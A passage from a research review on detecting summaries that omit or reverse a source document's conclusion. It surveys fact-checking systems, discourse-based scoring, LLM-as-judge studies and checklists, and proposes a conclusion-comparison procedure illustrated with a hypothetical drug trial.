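*The Missing Parts* (Tang, Wang and Tung, 2025) goes further with a system called TRACER, which matches a claim with evidence, infers what the claim is meant to imply, and estimates how much the hidden evidence affects that implication. Given R1, TRACER would need to infer "X helps heart-failure patients" and then detect that D6 undermines this. The accompanying benchmark, PolitiFact-Hidden, has 15,000 political claims. Adding TRACER to existing fact-checkers raised their F1 on half-true claims by up to 16 points.

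*Debating the Unspoken* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a debate instead. In its system, RADAR, one language-model agent plays a politician and another plays a scientist. They argue over the same retrieved evidence while a third acts as judge, and the debate stops once the reasoning seems sufficient. RADAR detected omissions more accurately than other single-agent and multi-agent systems. For R1, the politician could defend the early benefits while the scientist raised the deaths.

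Both systems are designed for fact-checking, so their results don't show how well they would work on summaries. Finding omitted evidence should be easier for summaries, because the evidence is in the source document. *RCMN* (2026), a study of misleading public messages, suggests that access to this evidence matters. Models that had only the claim and its context could often infer how readers would interpret a message, but they were much less reliable at identifying why it was misleading, particularly when the reason was omitted information. A summary checker could infer how readers would interpret the summary, then search the source for evidence that undermines that interpretation.

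Checking the evidence cited for a claim is not enough. In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) use a separate label, "undercutter", for evidence that supports a claim until one reads the surrounding context. Their method re-examines the evidence against the full claim, but they do not expect it to solve these cases, because the decisive context may be missing from the cited passage. For example, D2 is sufficient evidence for R1's sentence about breathlessness, but it does not mention the deaths.

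A useful checker would also show the user what is missing. *Latent Causal Void* (2026), a system for detecting misinformation, states the missing fact in a sentence instead of only naming a category such as "severity omission". For R1, a sentence such as "24 of 200 patients died on X and 12 of 200 on placebo" would let a user judge the omission without relying on a score.

### Weighting sentences by discourse structure

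Neither coverage scores nor half-truth checks test whether a summary connects its sentences correctly. *Discourse-Driven Evaluation*, by Yang Zhong and Diane Litman, accounts for discourse structure using Rhetorical Structure Theory, which divides a text into short units, roughly clauses, and joins them into a tree. Each join represents a relation, such as contrast or condition. A unit that carries the main point is called a nucleus, and one that supplements it is called a satellite.

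Zhong and Litman examined 3,138 sentences from summaries of scientific papers and government reports. Errors were more common in sentences with several units and in sentences far from the top of the tree. Their method, StructScore, uses both findings to adjust sentence scores from metrics such as AlignScore:

1. Parse the summary and give each sentence a centrality value x, which is higher if the sentence is nearer the top of the tree.
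2. Raise the sentence's score s to the power 1 + (x̄ − x), where x̄ is the average centrality in the summary.
3. Raise the result to the power 1 + h, where h is the height of the sentence's own part of the tree. A sentence with a single unit has h = 0.
4. Combine the adjusted scores into a score for the summary.

Suppose a one-unit sentence scores 0.30 and the average centrality is 0.6. If the sentence's own centrality is 0.3, the power is 1.3 and the score falls to 0.21. If its centrality is 0.9, the power is 0.7 and the score rises to 0.43.

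This moves scores in the wrong direction for catching a reversed conclusion. A parser would probably place R2's false recommendation near the top of the tree, since the other sentences seem to lead up to it, so StructScore would raise its low score. The rule is based on where errors usually occur, not on how much damage they do. Step 3 also lowers the score of "Patients on X walked farther at first, but more of them died," because the sentence joins two clauses. With an accurate checker, R1's score doesn't change, since 1 raised to any power is 1.

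StructScore can also split the source along its discourse tree instead of into fixed-length chunks. This might keep a statement together with the words that attribute it to someone. The table shows AUC-ROC before and after adding both the weights and the coarser of two ways of splitting the source:

| Summaries of | AlignScore | With StructScore | MiniCheck, by sentence | With StructScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
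| Scientific papers (arXiv) | 77.5 | 82.8 | 78.7 | 86.3 |
| Government reports | 87.0 | 86.0 | 83.2 | 88.1 |
| Groups of news articles | 46.7 | 46.2 | 57.7 | 38.5 |
| Legal opinions | 73.5 | 59.8 | 61.1 | 72.6 |

The gains on scientific papers are large, and most of MiniCheck's gain comes from splitting the source differently. On legal opinions, a set of only 50 summaries, the same change helps MiniCheck but hurts AlignScore. On the news groups, Zhong and Litman found that false sentences often had high scores, and the weighting amplified those scores.

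### Comparing the links themselves

StructScore uses the shape of the tree but not the relation types, which Zhong and Litman leave to future work. It therefore does not check whether a summary has turned a contrast into a cause. A direct check would compare the relation between two facts in the summary with their relation in the source. DoveScore does something similar for the order of events, but a relation check could also cover causes, contrasts and what "the difference" refers to.

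FineSurE's faithfulness step already includes categories for false links and wrong references. On FRANK's summaries, GPT-4 Turbo chose the right category for 19.4% of link errors and GPT-4o for 42.3%, while random guessing among the seven error types would give 14.3%. A model can choose the wrong category and still recognise that a sentence contains an error, so these figures don't measure how many false links went unnoticed. Both models are also now old.

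False alarms could make a relation check less useful. *A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency* (Zhong and Litman, 2025) compared evaluators on four sets of long-document summaries and found that advanced evaluators caught more errors in older summaries but were prone to false positives. It also found continuous scores more reliable than yes-or-no labels for comparing evaluators. Checking every pair of sentences in a ten-sentence summary takes 45 comparisons. If a checker wrongly rejects 2% of correct links, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag about 60% of fully correct summaries of that length. Checking only neighbouring sentences would reduce that to about 17%, but would miss links between sentences farther apart.

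The repairs cover different routes to a reversal:

| Route | Main-fact coverage | Half-truth verification | StructScore | Comparing relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting facts | Yes, with the right labels | Yes in principle | No | No |
| Reordering | No | No | No | Yes, if the false link is clear |
| Merging referents | Only if a main fact becomes unclear | No | No | Yes, if the checker resolves the reference |
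| Dropping an attribution | Misses the false claim, but may flag a missing verdict | Possibly, since the attribution is omitted context | Possibly, through better splitting of the source | Possibly, if it checks for lost attributions |

Discourse structure could also help choose the main facts. In the drug X report, D2 and D4 work like concessions because the early benefits do not change the authors' verdict, and D6 is the reason for that verdict. A good parser might therefore treat D7 as the nucleus, D6 as its support, and the early benefits as less central. R1 would then consist of background and concessions with no main point. None of these studies tested this, and it would be difficult with this report because the words "although" and "therefore" never appear in it, so the parser would have to infer both relations from the content.

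## Language models as judges of the whole summary

A large language model can often infer links between sentences that a discourse parser might miss in the drug X report. Researchers now use such models as judges, prompting them to score or label texts. A judge given the report and the summary together has all the information needed to catch both R1 and R2.

Whether a language model judge detects a reversed conclusion depends on the task it receives. In the simplest design, the judge gives one overall verdict or score for consistency. In another, it works through a checklist, which can include an item on reversed outcomes. In a third, it extracts the main conclusion from both the document and the summary and compares them. The first two designs are common, and most of the evidence is about them.

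### One overall verdict

A judge's verdict depends on how the prompt defines consistency. The judge instructions in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) list four kinds of error: facts that are not in the document, wrong names or numbers, wrong relations between things, and sentences that contradict the document. R2's recommendation contradicts D7, so R2 should fail. None of these covers omissions, so a judge that follows the instructions should pass R1.

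A model that reads both texts whole can still miss an error, even a stated one. The NLI model gave a partly unsupported summary a score of 0.91, and whole-text evaluation produced weak results on MontageLie.

*STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) tested earlier judges on subtler mistakes. GPT and Claude models wrote three summaries of each of 32 short stories that amateur writers had posted on Reddit. In one story, the narrator asks a woman to be his valentine, then kills her and cuts out her heart to eat it, but one summary describes someone who dreams of finding love. In another, the narrator speaks to a dead mother who had been cruel, and all three summaries present the conversation as pleasant or comforting. These mistakes resemble reversed conclusions because they reverse the story's point.

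People missed many of the errors too. When Subbiah and colleagues asked for one label per summary, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk called 97% of the summaries faithful, workers on Upwork 64%, and the researchers 45%. Three Upwork workers then labelled every sentence and agreed almost perfectly, but they found only 35 of the 60 unfaithful summaries the team eventually identified. The researchers found the rest through their own reading and by having workers review possible errors suggested by GPT-4. These suggestions led workers to find real mistakes, but also to judge some correct statements wrong.

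The language models did worse. These are their results against the final labels, under which 37.5% of the summaries were faithful:

| Judge | Summaries called faithful | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3, verdict only | 95% | 54.2% |
| Claude 3, reasoning first | 90% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4, verdict only | 71% | 57.8% |
| GPT-4, reasoning first | 94% | 52.8% |
| GPT-4, one claim at a time | 53% | 65.3% |

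Asking GPT-4 to reason first made it more lenient, and splitting the summary into claims worked better than judging it whole. Access to the whole summary therefore did little to help models of that generation. The test also provides little evidence about conclusions specifically. The annotators were told to ignore commentary on a story's themes, and the hardest errors to find tended to be small details, such as a wrong pronoun, while the easy ones usually concerned central events.

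### Asking about omissions

Much newer models can still overlook an omission if the prompt doesn't mention it. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models grade short security reports on 12 invented cloud systems. The models saw a full inventory of each system, and some reports left out one of the two weaknesses the researchers had planted there.

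When asked only whether a report was correct, Sonnet 5.5 passed every report that omitted a weakness, Haiku 5.5 passed 83% of them, and Opus 5.5 passed 75%. When given six questions written by hand for each system, Sonnet rejected every flawed report and still passed 96% of the correct ones. Sonnet could evidently detect the omissions when a question directed it to them.

For R1, the equivalent question would be "Does the summary mention the deaths?", but someone has to know beforehand that the deaths matter. A broader question, such as whether the summary mentions every important finding, suits summaries less well than security reports, which should be complete in a way a summary can't be.

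### The cost of a stricter checklist

Asgari and colleagues also tested checklists that apply to any summary. They used 146 human-labeled summaries of 38 conversations and meetings from the SummEdits dataset, half of them consistent and half inconsistent. Opus 5.5 wrote ten yes-or-no checks in order of importance, and a summary passed only if it satisfied all of them. The second check was whether the summary avoids contradicting the conversation, "including reversing a decision, stance, answer, or outcome".

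The table shows Sonnet 5.5's results with a single verdict and with the first three, the first six and all ten checks.

| Method | Consistent summaries passed | Inconsistent summaries caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single verdict | 91.1% | 76.0% | 83.6% |
| 3 checks | 86.3% | 77.4% | 81.9% |
| 6 checks | 79.5% | 80.8% | 80.2% |
| 10 checks | 76.7% | 83.6% | 80.2% |

Using ten checks instead of a single verdict caught five or six more of the 73 inconsistent summaries, but wrongly rejected ten or eleven more of the 73 consistent ones. That may be acceptable where a missed error is dangerous, but it doesn't make the judgments more accurate overall.

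These rates combine all the checks, so they don't show how well the check for reversals works. Also, many of the errors in SummEdits are minor. For one conversation about shopping, an inconsistent summary replaces butter with ghee. Another reverses the answer to whether there is milk in the fridge, but that is a detail rather than the conclusion of a document.

R2 should fail this checklist at the second check. R1 should pass all ten, because the prompt used to write the checks allowed summaries to leave information out. The checklist in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* has a better chance of catching R1 because it includes an item on the relative importance of key points. It also has an item on causal links that the source doesn't support, which could catch some reorderings.

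In the SummEdits experiment, Opus first revised the checklist using 46 labelled summaries, then reviewed its own work for gaps without using any labels. During this later review, it added a check that closely fits R1. The check covers omissions that make the rest of a summary misleading, such as reporting an outcome without its later reversal. R1 makes this kind of omission by reporting the early benefits without adding that they had gone by one year.

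The revised checklist was much worse at recognising consistent summaries. On the other 100 summaries, the share of consistent ones that passed fell from 78.4% to 54.9%. After a second review it was 58.8%, while the share of inconsistent ones caught had risen from 81.6% to 85.7%. Over the two reviews, the checklist came to catch two more inconsistent summaries and reject ten more consistent ones.

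The check on omissions may not have caused most of these rejections, since the same review also stopped allowing loose phrasing and reasonable interpretation. Some of the rejected summaries may have been misleading, but the task allowed omissions, so rejecting a summary like R1 would have counted as a mistake, as it would on the older benchmarks.

With the security reports, Opus made the opposite change. Using labelled examples, it had added an open question about any other real weakness in the inventory, which caught every report with an unanticipated omission. When Opus reviewed that checklist without labels, it removed the question from nearly every system's list, in one case calling it vague, and the catch rate fell from 100% to 25% in one run and 8% in another. Asgari and colleagues therefore recommend that automatic revision not be allowed to change checks that come from people or labelled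 data. All their judges were Claude models and their samples were small, but the largest of these changes are too big to be noise.

### False claims that keep every observation

A judge can also have all the relevant facts and still combine them wrongly. Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, built false claims to test this, starting from true claims about clinical trials, scientific tables and charts:

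1. GPT-5-mini listed five observations taken directly from the evidence.
2. It wrote three statements that each combined at least two observations, then three interpretations that each combined at least two of those statements.
3. It changed one of the six combined statements or interpretations and left every observation as it was.
4. It wrote a false claim that followed from the change.

One of the researchers checked the results by hand and kept 583 of 685 claims. In one example, a chart shows one program clearly beating another at a particular noise level, and the false claim extends this advantage to most of the noise levels shown. The equivalent for drug X would be "Patients on X were less breathless throughout the year", which is based on D2 but doesn't account for D5.

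Some claims are less subtle than intended. In the clinical example, where a trial accepts only Japanese women, a single sentence of the source refutes the false claim that women of any ethnic background can join.

The table gives the percentage of claims that three of the models accepted. The ordinary false claims come from existing benchmarks, where the error is usually a changed number, name or trend.

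| Model | Evidence | True claims | Ordinary false claims | False claims that keep the observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Clinical trials | 80.2 | 5.9 | 11.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Clinical trials | 86.1 | 13.4 | 26.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Clinical trials | 75.7 | 8.4 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Charts | 55.9 | 7.5 | 12.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Charts | 75.6 | 12.7 | 39.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Charts | 52.6 | 5.2 | 16.9 |

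Liu and colleagues tested eight commercial models on three kinds of evidence, and in all 24 comparisons the models accepted more of the new false claims than of the ordinary ones. This consistency matters because, with about 200 claims of each kind, a single gap of five points could be chance. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted fewer false claims than Gemini partly because they were stricter in general, and they also rejected about a fifth to a quarter of the true claims about trials and almost half of those about charts.

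Stricter instructions made Gemini reject more false claims but also more true ones, as the longer checklists had done with Sonnet. The instructions were either to require support for every part of a claim or to split the claim into parts first. Liu and colleagues conclude that such prompts change how cautious a model is without improving its ability to combine evidence.

Also giving the models the five observations, which are much like atomic facts, didn't consistently improve their accuracy. Adding the statements that combined the observations helped somewhat, and adding the interpretations as well brought accuracy close to the maximum for trials and tables. Part of this gain comes from the test's design, because each false claim came from altering one of those same statements or interpretations. Still, the result suggests that it is easier for models to compare a claim with a written conclusion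 than to work out the conclusion while judging the claim, which is a reason to extract the source's conclusion before judging the summary.

### Valid inferences that mislead

Unlike those claims, R1 contains nothing that is false as written, which makes it a harder case. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) address this kind of case in *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*. Some fact-checking systems translate claims into formal logic and accept whatever follows validly from true premises. Chan and colleagues argue that such systems will inevitably accept some misleading claims, because readers infer more from a statement than logically follows from it.

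One of their examples is "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her." Readers assume the fight came first and probably contributed to the decision. If John had already decided before the fight, both halves of the sentence are true, but the sentence is misleading.

In another example, the premise is that tariffs for France will go up by 10%. It follows logically that they may go up by 10%, but a reader will take this to mean that they may not. The trial report can be weakened in the same way. "It is possible that more patients died on X than on placebo" follows from D6, but it makes a counted result sound uncertain.

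A judge meant to catch such statements has to predict what readers will infer. Chan and colleagues propose claim expansion, in which a language model lists the conclusions readers are likely to draw from a claim and a logic-based system checks each one. The claim's score is the share of conclusions that pass. They add that training models to follow formal logic strictly could make them worse at predicting the conclusions readers will draw.

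For R1, the model's list of inferences might include "X helps people with heart failure" and "The trial found no serious harm", which the report doesn't support. But if the model also lists eight inferences that the report does support, R1 scores 0.8, and the average hides the reversal again. The inference about the main conclusion therefore needs to be judged separately. Chan and colleagues support their argument with examples from linguistics and psychology but don't test the method.

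One objection is that readers differ. A cardiologist who reads R1 will probably wonder about deaths immediately, while a patient may not. Zhang and colleagues' annotators often disagreed about which summaries were misleading. Judgments based on readers' reactions are also harder to verify. Anyone who doubts that R2 is wrong can check D7, but a dispute about R1 depends on what an imagined reader would think. Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that the model simulating the reader may produce irrelevant inferences or reproduce social biases.

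This objection is a good reason to report the literal verdict separately, but the other standard can still be tested. Researchers could show R1 to people who haven't read the trial report, ask them whether doctors should use X, and record the share who say yes. Doing this for every summary would be too expensive, but a few hundred summaries would be enough to measure how well a model predicts readers' answers.

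### Comparing the two conclusions

Extracting and comparing conclusions could work as follows:

1. Give a model only the source. Ask what main question it addresses, how it answers that question, and which sentences give the answer. Allow the reply "no single conclusion".
2. In a new session, give a model only the summary and the question from step 1. Ask what a reader with no other information would conclude, and whether the summary states this or merely suggests it. Allow the reply "no answer".
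3. Label the two answers as the same, opposite, different but not opposite, or missing from the summary.
4. Show the user both answers and the sentences behind them.

For the trial report, step 1 should produce the question "Should doctors use X for heart failure?" and the answer no, citing D7. These are the answers one would hope for in the next two steps:

| Summary | Answer from the summary alone | Stated or suggested | Comparison |
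|---|---|---|---|
| F | No | Stated | Same |
| R2 | Yes | Stated | Opposite |
| R1 | Probably yes | Suggested | Opposite |
| D1 alone | No answer | Neither | Missing |

Unlike the effect-direction classifiers used for medical reviews, this procedure can handle a recommendation such as R2's. It can also distinguish R1 from a harmless summary that only describes how the trial was run, but that distinction depends entirely on step 2. With a cautious model, the answer might be that R1 contains too little information to recommend a drug, and R1 would then get the same label as D1 alone.

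The model can also supply a conclusion that the summary doesn't suggest. A judge that has just read about the deaths may use them to interpret R1, which is why step 2 needs a new session. Even in a new session, the model might use what it learned in training. If X were a real drug that regulators had withdrawn because of deaths, the model might answer no for that reason, and R1 would pass. Replacing the drug's name with a neutral label would reduce this risk.

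Documents with more than one conclusion cause a different problem. Suppose a trial finds that X helps younger patients and harms older ones. If step 1 returns only the harm, a faithful summary that begins with the benefit could look like a reversal. The procedure could use a separate question for each group, but someone would have to decide how many groups to include.

It also checks only the final answer. A summary that keeps D7 but moves D5 after the death figures still advises against X, so it passes despite the misplaced sentence.

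### Published tests of parts of the procedure

No published work seems to test this procedure on summaries labelled as reversing their source's conclusion. The checklist study, *When Verification Fails* and StorySumm don't measure such reversals separately. Three other recent works test parts of the procedure.

The closest study is *What's Left Unsaid?*, which examines news previews. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 each interpreted a headline and image alone, interpreted the full article, and labelled the preview misleading if the two interpretations differed substantially. The researchers kept 6,000 previews on which both models gave the same label, and human annotators agreed with more than 94% of the labels they checked. This filter favours clear cases, so the agreement is little evidence of how well the models judge previews that different readers would interpret differently.

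The researchers then tested other models on 1,000 of these previews. Without extra training, a small Qwen model found 42% of the misleading ones and a much larger one found 76%. Writing out the interpretations had mixed results. One fine-tuned model was 87% accurate when it judged the previews end to end but 78% accurate when it worked in stages, and the share of misleading previews it found fell from 80% to 57%. The study's final system, OMGuard, also writes both interpretations before judging. It found 88% of the misleading previews and was 86% accurate. Comparing the interpretations explicitly can therefore work well, but a mistake in either one can carry over into the verdict.

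*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) compares decisions instead of interpretations. A model reads a company's management report or earnings call, or a summary of it, and makes a financial judgment on a scale from pessimistic to optimistic. When the model reread the same source, its decision changed for 7.0% of the management reports and 5.7% of the calls. When it read a summary instead, its decision changed more than twice as often, and this held for all four models used to write the summaries. A changed decision isn't always a reversed one, and the decision is the model's own rather than a conclusion in the source. But the rereading figures show that a single comparison could flag a faithful summary by chance. Repeating steps 1 and 2 several times would show which answers are stable.

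*MedConclusion* (2026) uses a language model to compare generated conclusions of biomedical studies with the published ones. One of its scores is the share that don't contradict the original. When models wrote an unconstrained summary instead of a conclusion, they often kept the broad meaning but chose different details. Agreement on numbers fell by 22 points for GPT-5.4 and 28 points for Gemini 3 Flash. If step 3 compared every detail, it would flag many such harmless differences, so it should compare only the answers to the main question.
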